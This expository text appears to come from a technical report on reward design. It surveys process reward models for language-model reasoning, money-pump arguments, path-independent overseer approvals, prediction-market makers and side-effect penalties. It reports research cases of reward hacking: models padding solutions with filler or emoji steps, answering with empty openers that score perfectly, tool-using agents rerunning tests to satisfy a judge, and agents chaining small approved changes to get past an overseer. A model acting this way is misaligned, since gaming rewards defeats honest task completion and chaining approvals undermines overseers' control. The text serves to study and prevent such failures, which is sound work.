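The counterfactual construction works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy and defines the reward function as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote there an hour ago, the agent cannot influence the reward function. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the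 contents itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope but gains nothing by doing so.

Such a definition is demanding because the designer must decide in advance what counts as asking and whose answer matters. It also conflicts with overseers' common wish to correct an agent's goals while it works. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, but they leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

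## Step scores in training language models

A language model usually solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning line by line before answering. In training, a program can check the answer and reward the model for getting it right. This reward comes only once, at the end, so it doesn't show which lines helped. A *process reward model* gives more frequent feedback. It is a second language model that reads the solution so far and scores each step, typically between 0 and 1.

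In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a process reward model at OpenAI. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the reward model learned to predict the labels. The researchers used it only to choose among finished solutions. A language model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and the highest-scoring solution was correct 78.2% of the time.

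Using step scores to choose among finished solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them. If the scores become a training reward, the model learns to write solutions that score well, and to use whatever number of steps raises its score.

### The model decides where a step ends

An overseer who counts database calls decides what a step is, but with written reasoning the developer picks a separator and the model places it. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start each step on a new line, while *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the text at blank lines. A model can therefore write the same argument as one step or as ten, and it can add steps that contribute nothing.

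Whether adding filler raises a solution's score depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up by default. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, and *VersaPRM* (2025) lists three more options: the minimum, the mean and the score of the last step. The table compares all five methods on a solution with three steps that score 0.9 each. The filler is three harmless remarks at the end that score 0.99 each.

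| Rule | Three steps of 0.9 | Six steps of 0.9 | Three steps of 0.9, then filler | The three steps merged into one of 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 5.40 | 5.67 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The sum rises with every extra step that has a positive score, however low. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, so it favours short solutions. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias but found that it mattered little for choosing among finished solutions, where the minimum did almost as well as the product, at 77.6%. The mean stays the same if the extra steps are of average quality and rises if they score better than the real work. The minimum doesn't change as long as the extra steps score above the weakest step, and the model gains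 most by leaving the weakest step out.

If each of the three steps has a 0.9 chance of being correct given that the earlier ones are, the merged step scores 0.73, the chance that all three are correct. The product is therefore split-invariant when the probabilities are accurate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of each probability as the reward, which turns the product into a sum and satisfies the additivity rule. The minimum and the mean, by contrast, both rise from 0.73 to 0.90 when the model splits the merged step into three. Real scores are rarely as consistent as these. If the process reward model also gives the merged step 0.9, merging raises the product from 0.73 to 0.90.

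Some developers adjust the mean. *P2S* (2026) gives later steps more weight, so that a model can explore and correct itself early on without much penalty. The position of filler therefore affects the score. With these weights, the filler in the table raises the mean to 0.948 if it comes at the end of the solution and to 0.942 if it comes at the beginning. *PRISM* (2026) bases its score on the share of correct steps, but keeps it below 0.3 if a verifier judges the final answer wrong and at 0.5 or above if the verifier judges it right. Steps that look good can therefore raise a wrong solution's score only within the lower range.

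The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what a score means. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish the probability that a step is correct from the probability that the solution will eventually succeed. The product and the minimum suit the probability of correctness. Estimates of eventual success overlap because each is based on everything written so far, so multiplying them counts the same doubts repeatedly, and the last estimate is a better summary. When the researchers picked the best of eight solutions, the last score worked best for process reward models trained on estimates of success, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on judgements of correctness.

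### What happened when models trained on the sum

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the scores a process reward model gave its steps. The model began to write more and more short steps, some only a single word or an emoji. In one solution, such steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but each still increased the sum. The solution's total was 146.42, which requires at least 140 steps.

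Two common remedies for padding, dividing the total score by the number of steps and deducting a fixed penalty for each step, did not reliably work. Gao and colleagues took a correct solution and repeated its last sentence many times. With enough repetitions, the padded version outscored the original under both methods. A fixed penalty deters only steps that score less than the penalty.

They then proposed two repairs. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a filler step that scores 0.12 costs the model 0.78, and one that scores 0.95 earns nothing. *Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step, and pays nothing for the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers. For four steps with scores r₁ to r₄, the total is

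(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ + 0 = r₁.

The table shows accuracy on MATH. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most likely next word, and "sampled" means it drew each word at random according to its probability.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
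| Correct answer + clipping | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Correct answer + both repairs | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because the model got worse after that. The repairs undid the damage but improved little on using the reward for correct answers alone. The two repairs together raised greedy accuracy on MATH by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points in five of six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and lowered it by 0.4 points in the sixth.

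Delta makes the total independent of the number of steps, but the total still depends on the score of the first step, which the model chooses. Likewise, from any later step before the last, the remaining step rewards add up to that step's score. Training therefore still favours whichever step scores highest at the moment, even though repeating it no longer adds to the total.

### Taking the minimum

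Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the labels from OpenAI and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The reward model's scores could be negative, so a language model could raise the sum by leaving out steps with negative scores as well as by padding. Remarks about how to approach a problem scored well and wrong calculations scored badly, so the language model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. Training on the sum collapsed after 25 updates for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. After 80 updates, its average accuracy on five tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

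Their alternative lets the worst step determine the value of the whole solution. In practice they used a weighted average in which a step with score r has weight exp(−r/0.1), so a step scoring 0.5 has about 55 times the weight of one scoring 0.9. Padding a solution with high-scoring steps can still raise its value slightly. A solution with one step scoring 0.5 and two scoring 0.9 has a value of 0.51, which rises to 0.56 if there are ten steps scoring 0.9 instead of two.

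Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached an average of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. But at update 270, the step scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to answer with "Thank you." or nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from start to finish and scores each step without information about whether another follows, so it scored these responses as harmless openings. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone.

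A different failure appeared when training subtracted from each step's score the average step score of the model's other answers to the same problem. Answers with more steps incurred this deduction more times, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step without a blank line. Training can thus push the number of steps up or down, depending on the details of the reward. Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), list both needless extra steps and suspiciously few steps among known failures.

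Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four tests rose only from about 45% to 46%, so the evidence that checked answers stabilize training is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy. Checked answers did not always prevent training from collapsing. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for another model, it began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

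Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found an even faster collapse with the minimum. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, using only scores from a process reward model that looks for the first mistake. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which gets a perfect minimum score because it contains no mistake.

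### Rewarding progress

Another approach scores a step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Suppose this chance is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the model finds a good method, still 0.5 after it restates the problem, and 0.9 after the main calculation. The rewards are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, and they add up to

(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.5 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The chance of success is a potential, so if each step earns the change in that chance, the total is the final chance minus the initial one. Restating the problem ten more times would add nothing. If each step earned the chance itself, the total would be 1.9 with the restatement and 1.4 without it.

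When a language model writes a solution, the state is everything it has written so far, and unlike changes to a database, the text can't be undone. Only one route leads to each state, as on Jenner and colleagues' forking road, so any step score is formally a difference of potentials. This is true even of summed scores, whose potential is the running total. But a running total can grow without limit, whereas a chance of success stays between 0 and 1, so a solution scored by changes in that chance can't gain more than 1 in total. An accurate estimate of that chance also barely changes when the model adds filler.

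Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, tested this idea on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They found that it matters which model finishes the solution. A very strong model can succeed from almost any starting point, even a useless one, and a very weak model fails from all of them, so in both cases the chance of success hardly changes from step to step. The researchers therefore measured progress with a separate model of intermediate strength, which could be weaker than the one in training. On MATH, accuracy was more than 7% higher than after training on a learned score for the final answer, and training was five to six times more efficient.

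When training rewarded the chance of success instead of the change in it, the model learned to open its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often failed to solve the problem. Restating a problem leaves a strong model's chance of success high, so the restatement earned a reward without making any progress.

Setlur and colleagues credited each step with its own change in the chance of success and ignored the changes that followed. If they had included the later changes, the intermediate terms would have cancelled, leaving no useful information beyond the outcome, which the model was already learning from. Progress rewards helped because they gave credit early, but this meant losing the shaping theorem's guarantee, so the theorem doesn't explain the benefit.

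More recent methods differ in how closely they follow the theorem. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) keeps the theorem's conditions, including a final potential of zero. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards the improvement from one segment of a solution to the next but lets failed attempts keep their final potential as partial credit. *SHAPE* (2026) applies a discount that depends on length, so the total varies with length by design. It improved accuracy while using fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

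### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the estimated chance of success in each state is the true chance plus an error. Adding up the changes in the estimate cancels the errors at intermediate steps and leaves only the final error minus the starting error. The starting error is the same for every solution to a given problem. If the developer replaces the final estimate with a check of the answer, the final error disappears too.

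Credit for individual steps remains unreliable, however. Developers often estimate the chance of success by having a model complete the solution several times and counting the correct answers. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used eight completions. If the true chance is 0.5, the standard error of such an estimate is about 0.18, and that of the difference between two independent estimates is 0.25, which is too large to reliably detect real progress of 0.1.

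More completions reduce the noise but not the systematic errors. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may reach the right answer from a wrong step, or make a mistake after a correct one. They compared process reward models on ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find the first error in a solution and scores them on both faulty and correct solutions. A model trained on 860,000 examples labelled using completions scored 40.1 on average, while one trained on 264,000 examples labelled by people scored 56.5.

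The final estimate is the most open to manipulation, because it depends on text that the model in training writes. Tiwari and colleagues also trained their small model using the estimated chance of success after the last step as the reward. This reward differs from the telescoped total only by the estimate at the start, so adding steps did not in itself increase it. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

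To find out what the model had learned, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. Low accuracy alone would prove little, because AIME problems are very hard for such a small model. The drop after rephrasing is stronger evidence, because the wording should not affect the chance that the reasoning is right. Telescoping removes the reward for adding steps, but it can't stop a model from learning to write endings that the estimator overrates.

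### Agents that use tools

For an agent that searches the web or runs code, a step is often a tool call, and some of the same failures appear. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), an agent may make a required search and then guess the answer without using the results. Step scoring is also harder to test for these agents than in mathematics, the source of most labelled data. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) addresses this gap with human judgements of how effective each step was in a range of tool-using tasks.

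*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that had to show repeated attempts to fix and retest a program. It could satisfy the language model judging its work by running the same test several times. The remedy is a separate check that scores each tool call −1 if it matches a known pattern, such as repetition, and 0 otherwise. As with clipping, extra calls can never earn a positive total from this check. An agent trained on it alone could get the highest possible score by making no calls, so the other rewards have to provide the incentive to do the work.

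## Money-pump arguments

The loop test checks whether an agent can return to its starting state with a nonzero total score. Decision theorists apply a similar test to preferences. An agent whose preferences run in a circle is called a money pump, because someone can charge it for every step around the circle and leave it with what it had at the start, minus the money. An overseer who approves exchanges one at a time can have the same weakness, because approvals that each look reasonable can add up to a bad result.

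### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a professor in 1955 who is offered contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in both cases the extra prestige is worth $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. The dean charges $20 each time to replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A. The professor is left with the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

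No potential can represent these preferences. A potential u would have to give a higher number to whichever contract the professor prefers, so that u(C) > u(A), u(B) > u(C) and u(A) > u(B). These imply u(A) > u(A), which is impossible. Each exchange is worth at least $20 to the professor, so the step scores around the loop add up to at least $60, while changes in a potential would add up to zero.

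Economists look for the same pattern in records of what people buy. In an example from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), a consumer buys one basket of goods when a second basket costs $1 less, and later buys the second when the first costs $1 less. A trader could have sold the consumer the chosen basket and bought the other one each time, for a total profit of $2. A trader cannot profit this way from a consumer who has a utility function u, measured in dollars, and always picks the basket with the highest utility minus price. Such a consumer pays more for basket x than for basket y only if u(x) − u(y) is at least the price difference, and these utility differences sum to zero around a cycle of purchases.

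### Foresight and the upfront pump

The standard money pump works on an agent that chooses myopically, treating each trade as if it were the last. The exploiter needs only one payment. Let A− be contract A minus a payment so small that the agent still prefers A− to B. The agent starts with A, then swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A−.

Gustafsson finds this version unconvincing because losing money to someone who knows more is not a sign of irrationality. In a fair test, the agent must know all the offers in advance. It can then use backward induction, working out its last choice first and reasoning back to the present. It would accept the last trade, because it prefers A− to B. Accepting the second trade therefore leads to A−, which the agent likes less than C, so it would refuse that trade. Accepting the first trade therefore leads to C, which it prefers to A. The agent makes only the first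 trade and loses no money.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that foresight does not stop. The exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, making at most three offers in total. An agent that reasons by backward induction accepts all three trades and ends up with A−. But this reasoning assumes that, even after an irrational choice, the agent would continue to choose rationally and trust itself to do so. An agent that had just chosen irrationally would have some reason to doubt that its later choices would be rational.

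*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids the problem by putting the payment first. The agent again starts with A and knows all the offers, but the game ends as soon as it accepts one. The table is easiest to read from the bottom row up.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay a little and keep A | A− | B | accept |
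| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | accept |

The agent pays at the first offer, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three.

This argument only requires the agent to stay rational, and to trust its own rationality, as long as it has made no irrational choice. Suppose it could rationally refuse offer 1. It would then still be rational at offer 2. If it refused that offer too, it would expect to end up with C. It prefers B to C, so refusing would be a mistake, and it would accept B instead. But it prefers A− to B, so refusing offer 1 was a mistake after all.

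The exploiter can make the loss as large as it likes if one cent is never enough to reverse any of the agent's preferences. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it B for two cents, the one before that A for three cents, and so on. With a long enough series, the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the first offer to keep what it already has.

The upfront pump would be hard to detect from a record of trades. The agent makes a single payment and never holds B or C. The loop exists only in the agent's expectations about what it would do later, so a monitor that looks for round trips finds none.

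### Refusing the last trade

All these pumps depend on the premise that a choice's rationality depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already passed up. Gustafsson calls this premise Decision-Tree Separability.

An agent with a memory can violate this premise. Suppose it never takes an option it likes less than one it has already given up or turned down. In the standard pump, it swaps A for C and then refuses B, because it has given up A and prefers A to B. In the upfront pump, it would refuse C at the third offer, because it has turned down B and prefers B to C. It therefore expects to keep A if it refuses everything, and has no reason to pay at the first offer.

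An approver can keep track of past choices for an agent that has no memory. If the professor's exchanges needed approval from someone with a list of past contracts, that person would see that the third exchange buys back contract A at a total cost of $60. They could refuse it, which would leave the professor with contract B and a loss of $40. The rule about options already given up stops the process one exchange earlier, with contract C and a loss of $20.

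Philosophers call such behaviour resolute choice, which means following an earlier plan even when one would choose differently without it. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and argues that none of them answers the money-pump argument.

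In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan against its own preference. At the third offer of the upfront pump, for example, it keeps A although it would rather have C. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences are supposed to include everything it cares about. The agent could instead change its preferences to fit the plan. But if it has to give up its circular preferences to escape the pump, that supports the claim that something was wrong with them.

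Making a plan might remove the agent's ability to deviate from it, but Gustafsson replies that people can usually still break their plans. If an agent could bind itself, doing so would be an extra option at the start, and the exploiter could design a situation in which that option costs more than it saves.

The agent might also care about keeping to its plan, or about not being pumped. Some philosophers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about how to act on one's other preferences. Gustafsson argues that it is an ordinary preference. If so, the description of each outcome has to include how the agent reached it, and "A−" and "A− after passing up a free A" are different outcomes. The history is then part of the state, as with the database's log of deletions, so the agent never returns to an earlier state.

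He objects that the free A is a sunk cost. By the last trade of the standard pump, the agent can no longer get the free A, so it has no reason to let that option affect the choice between A− and B. He also points out that if outcomes may include any detail, every sequence of choices has some set of preferences that justifies it, and no behaviour could count as irrational. An overseer who adds history to the state faces a similar risk, because if every step creates a state that the overseer regards as new, there are no loops left to test.

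Most of these objections have little force against someone designing an approval system. If a payment program refuses to buy back what it has just sold, the refusal need not be justified at that moment, as long as the rule serves the people who installed it. The objection about practical drawbacks still applies, since keeping records takes resources and refusing trades can mean losing gains.

### Preferences with gaps

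The sixth version of resolute choice matters for agents whose preferences are incomplete. Such an agent may have no preference between an apple and an orange without being indifferent between them. Charging it a cent for the apple distinguishes the two cases, because an indifferent agent would then choose the orange, while an agent with a *preferential gap* still couldn't rank them.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can also lead to a loss. An agent with an apple might swap it for an orange, then trade the orange and a dollar to get the apple back. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. An exploiter cannot count on this, because the agent's preferences also allow it to keep the orange. A cautious agent would refuse the first swap, because it could end up worse off than if it had kept the apple and could not end up with anything it prefers to the apple.

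Gustafsson constructs a pump that uses this caution against the agent. With illustrative prices, the agent has an apple and knows that it will get up to four offers, with the game ending when it accepts one:

1. pay $1 and keep the apple;
2. pay $2 and keep the apple;
3. swap the apple for an orange;
4. swap the apple for an orange and pay $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent could accept or refuse, because it can't rank the apple against the orange minus $1. Refusing the free orange at the third offer could therefore leave it with the orange minus $1, and can't get it anything it prefers to the orange. Being cautious, it takes the free orange. At the second offer, it chooses between the apple minus $2 and the orange, which it can't rank either. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2, and can't get it anything it prefers to the apple minus $1. So it accepts the first offer and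 pays $1 to keep the apple it already has.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) rejects this conclusion. He argues that money-pump results are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false. His counterexample is an agent that never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Such an agent refuses to pay $1 or $2. If it then refuses the free orange, the rule forbids it from taking the orange minus $1, so it ends up with an apple or an orange and all its money. The same rule made the agent with circular preferences keep A when it preferred C, but this agent never has to act against a preference, because the rule only settles choices between options it can't rank.

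Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He agrees that the rule would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why rationality would. An agent that has refused the free orange and now takes the orange minus $1 is choosing between two options it can't rank, and in his view the earlier refusal is no longer relevant. The two disagree partly because they address different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is also responding to predictions that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. Thornley's objection succeeds as a response to those predictions, because an agent can follow the rule without giving up anything it prefers, even if it would be equally rational not to follow it.

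Other work on incomplete preferences does not depend on money pumps. Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are so common in ordinary life that decision theory should advise people who have them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises a difficulty for any such theory by proving that two plausible principles conflict if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. The first is that adding the same chance of a third prize to two lotteries should not change which one the agent prefers. The second is that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible prize in the first to some possible prize in the second.

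### Choosing from a menu in stages

So far, the path has been a sequence of trades. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied a version in which someone divides a menu into parts and chooses from each part before making a final choice. Let C(S) be the set of acceptable options from a menu S, where C now stands for choice. The choice is path-independent if, for any two menus S and T,

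C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)),

where S ∪ T is the menu that contains everything in either. Holding heats and then a final gives the same winners as one big race.

Choosing the cheapest of several quotes is path-independent, but choosing the second cheapest is not. A committee that chooses the second cheapest picks $20 from quotes of $10, $20 and $30. If it first compares only the $10 and $20 quotes, it picks $20, and when it then compares that with the $30 quote, it picks $30. Whoever controls the order of the quotes can therefore influence the result.

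Circular preferences also violate path independence. If the professor compares A with B and then compares the winner with C, the result is C. If the professor instead starts with B and C and then compares the winner with A, the result is A.

An overseer whose preferences contain no cycles can still fail to be path-independent. Suppose it prefers plan x to plan y and y to z, can't rank x against z, and rejects any plan when the menu contains a better one. From the full menu, only x survives, because x beats y and y beats z. But if the overseer compares x and y first, it rejects y, which was the only plan that beat z, so both x and z survive.

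A choice rule can also be path-independent without following any preference between pairs. Suppose the overseer always keeps the fastest plan and the cheapest plan. One plan is fast and expensive, another is slow and cheap, and a third is in between on both speed and price. The overseer keeps the third plan when comparing it with either of the others alone, but drops it when all three are available. No ranking of pairs would produce this pattern, since neither of the other plans beats the third in a pair. Yet dividing the menu never changes the final result, because the fastest and cheapest plans overall are also the fastest and cheapest in any part of the menu that contains them, so the overseer always keeps them.

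### A test for approving one exchange at a time

An overseer who reviews an agent's changes as they come up sees only the current state and a proposed new one, not the full set of options. The money-pump argument suggests testing whether a series of approved changes can end in a state that the overseer would have refused at the start.

The answer is no if approval is transitive, meaning that whenever the overseer would approve going from s to t and from t to u, they would also approve going directly from s to u. Checking every set of three states is enough, because any longer chain can then be shortened one step at a time. Checks on triangles missed the problem in the ring of four states described earlier because the ring had no shortcut across it. Here, we can ask the overseer about any two states, even if the agent could never go directly from one to the other.

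If an overseer approves an exchange exactly when it does not lower some fixed potential, then an overseer who approves every step in a chain would also approve the whole chain as a single exchange. No approved step lowers the potential, so the chain doesn't lower it either.

An overseer can easily fail without having circular preferences, just by capping the loss from each change separately. If it approves any change that loses fewer than five customer records, the agent can empty the table four records at a time. Gustafsson has a similar example of small differences adding up, in which a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three.

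To pass the test, the overseer can compare each proposed state with the starting state and approve it only if fewer than five records are missing in total. This works only if the overseer stores the starting state and keeps it fixed as the reference point.

Gaps in the overseer's preferences cause a different failure. If the overseer approves every exchange that does not make things worse, the agent can swap an apple for an orange and then the orange for an apple minus a dollar. Approving only exchanges for something at least as good prevents this, but it also blocks the first swap when the agent could next trade the orange for an apple plus a dollar, so the overseer forgoes the dollar. An overseer who remembers the apple can allow the first swap and still refuse to trade the orange for the apple minus a dollar.

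A failed test shows that a harmful chain of approvals exists, but not that any agent will find it. Gustafsson considers the likelihood of meeting an exploiter irrelevant because he thinks rationality should not depend on luck. The likelihood does matter to an overseer, and it is higher if training rewards the agent for getting changes approved. A failure can also be harmless if the overseer learned something along the way. An overseer who refuses a new database layout on Monday and approves it in stages by Friday, after seeing each stage work, has not necessarily made a mistake.

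Passing the money-pump test proves only that the overseer's approvals are consistent. An overseer who thinks an empty table is the best state would pass while approving every deletion. The test also doesn't detect harm that occurs along the way and disappears before the end, and it covers only finite chains. Gustafsson describes an endless series of trades in which each trade gives the agent more money, so any finite number of them leaves it better off, but an agent that accepts them all has to return everything and pay extra.

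### A market maker that charges by the state

An overseer can set prices for exchanges instead of approving or refusing them. Designers of prediction markets have worked out in detail how to do this without rewarding traders for splitting their orders. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to buy or sell these shares at prices that depend on earlier trades.

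Suppose there are two outcomes, yes and no, and let the state q = (q₁, q₂) be the number of shares of each that traders hold. A cost-function market maker has a function C(q), where C now stands for cost, and charges

C(q′) − C(q)

for a trade that moves the state from q to q′. The cost function is a potential, so the charges telescope. Li and Vaughan (2013), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers*, build on a proof that the converse also holds: if a trader always pays the same for a bundle of shares however they divide the order, then the prices must come from a cost function.

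The best-known example is Hanson's logarithmic rule,

C(q) = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

where b controls how slowly prices move. With b = 100 and no shares sold, C is 100 · ln 2, or about 69.31. After a trader buys 50 yes shares, it is about 97.41, so the purchase costs 28.09. If the trader buys 25 shares and then another 25, the first batch costs 13.28 and the second 14.81, which again makes 28.09.

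Under this rule, the price of one more yes share is 0.50 at the start, 0.562 after 25 shares and 0.622 after 50. The cost function prevents problems that would arise if a market maker used a simpler method and charged for a whole order at the price before the trade, or at the price after it. In the table, the round trip is buying 50 shares in one order and selling them in one order.

| Pricing method | 50 shares in one order | Two orders of 25 | Trader's profit on a round trip |
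|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the trade | 25.00 | 26.55 | 6.12 |
| Price after the trade | 31.12 | 29.62 | −6.12 |
| Cost function | 28.09 | 28.09 | 0 |

If the market maker charges the price from before each trade, a trader can buy 50 shares for 25.00, sell them for 31.12, and repeat, which makes the market maker a money pump. Charging the price from after each trade prevents this, but traders can then get a better deal by splitting their trades. Using the cost function avoids both problems and, like counting missing records, does not require linking accounts.

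The same idea applies to exchanges that trade assets for one another without cash. Frongillo, Papireddygari and Waggoner (2023), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets*, study exchanges that accept a trade only if it leaves a function of their reserves unchanged. Uniswap, a popular exchange for digital tokens, keeps the product of its two reserves constant. If it holds 100 units of each token, a trader who pays in 100 units of one receives 50 of the other, since 200 × 50 = 100 × 100. A trader who instead pays in 50 units twice receives 33.3 and then 16.7, also 50 in total. Frongillo and colleagues prove that an exchange must keep such a function constant if traders can't gain by splitting trades, if it always offers some rate between any two assets, and if it never accepts a trade when the trader could have had a strictly better one. Their result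 leaves out transaction fees. Cartea, Drissi and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Market Makers Designs Beyond Constant Functions*, found that designs without a constant function need extra conditions to stop traders from profiting on round trips.

### What path independence costs the market maker

The designer of a logarithmic market has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. If b is too small, prices jump around in a busy market, and if it is too large, traders can't afford to move them. A larger b also raises the market maker's maximum loss, which is b · ln 2 with two outcomes, or 69.31 in the example. Ideally, prices would become steadier as trading volume grew.

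Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010), in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, proved that a path-independent market maker can't do this without giving up its protection against arbitrage, meaning a guaranteed profit for a trader. The reason is that one yes share and one no share together always pay exactly $1. If the pair costs less than $1, traders can buy pairs for a certain profit, and if it costs more, they can sell pairs for one. So selling k pairs must raise the cost function by exactly k:

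C(q₁ + k, q₂ + k) = C(q₁, q₂) + k.

The pairs already sold add the same k to the cost before and after the next order, so k cancels when the order's price is calculated as the difference. The price therefore can't depend on how many pairs the market maker has already sold. Li and Vaughan give the example of an election market that has sold 100 shares on the Democrat and none on the Republican. Its prices are the same as if it had sold 10,100 and 10,000, and the next order moves them by the same amount in both cases.

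Selling creates a further difficulty. If one trader buys 1,000 shares and another sells 1,000, the net number of shares returns to where it was, so a market with equally heavy buying and selling looks the same as one with no trading. Trading volume increases with every purchase and sale, so it cannot be calculated from the net number of shares.

Li and Vaughan solve both problems by banning traders from selling shares. The number of shares bought can then only increase, so the state records the volume. The prices of yes and no can add up to more than $1 without creating arbitrage, because nobody can sell an overpriced pair. A trader who wants to get rid of a yes share can buy a no share. If that costs c, this is equivalent to selling the yes share for 1 − c, which is usually less than the price of buying one, so reversing a purchase now costs money. Splitting a purchase into smaller ones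 still doesn't change the total price.

Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014), in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, asked whether a market maker could do better by using the full history of trades. They considered five goals:

- the market maker's losses have a limit;
- traders have no arbitrage;
- buying a bundle of shares never makes it cheaper to buy the same bundle again;
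- prices become steadier as volume grows;
- the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks towards zero as volume grows.

Abernethy and colleagues proved that no market with at least two kinds of shares can meet all five goals, unless the payoffs are the same whatever happens. Ordinary cost-function markets lack steadier prices, and Li and Vaughan's buy-only markets lack a shrinking gap. Abernethy and colleagues designed a market that meets the other four goals but can lower the price of a bundle after someone buys it. Their impossibility proof holds even if the price depends on the full sequence of past trades.

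## Penalties for side effects

A cost-function market maker charges for every change in the state, whoever makes it. Designers of reinforcement-learning agents have tried similar penalties for side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task doesn't require. An agent that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so these designers penalise change in general and rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty when the task requires a change.

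Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the choices that go into such a penalty. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s, b),

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, b is a *baseline* state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent that makes omelettes still breaks eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large. It walks around the vase, because the shortcut saves only a few steps.

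### Three baselines

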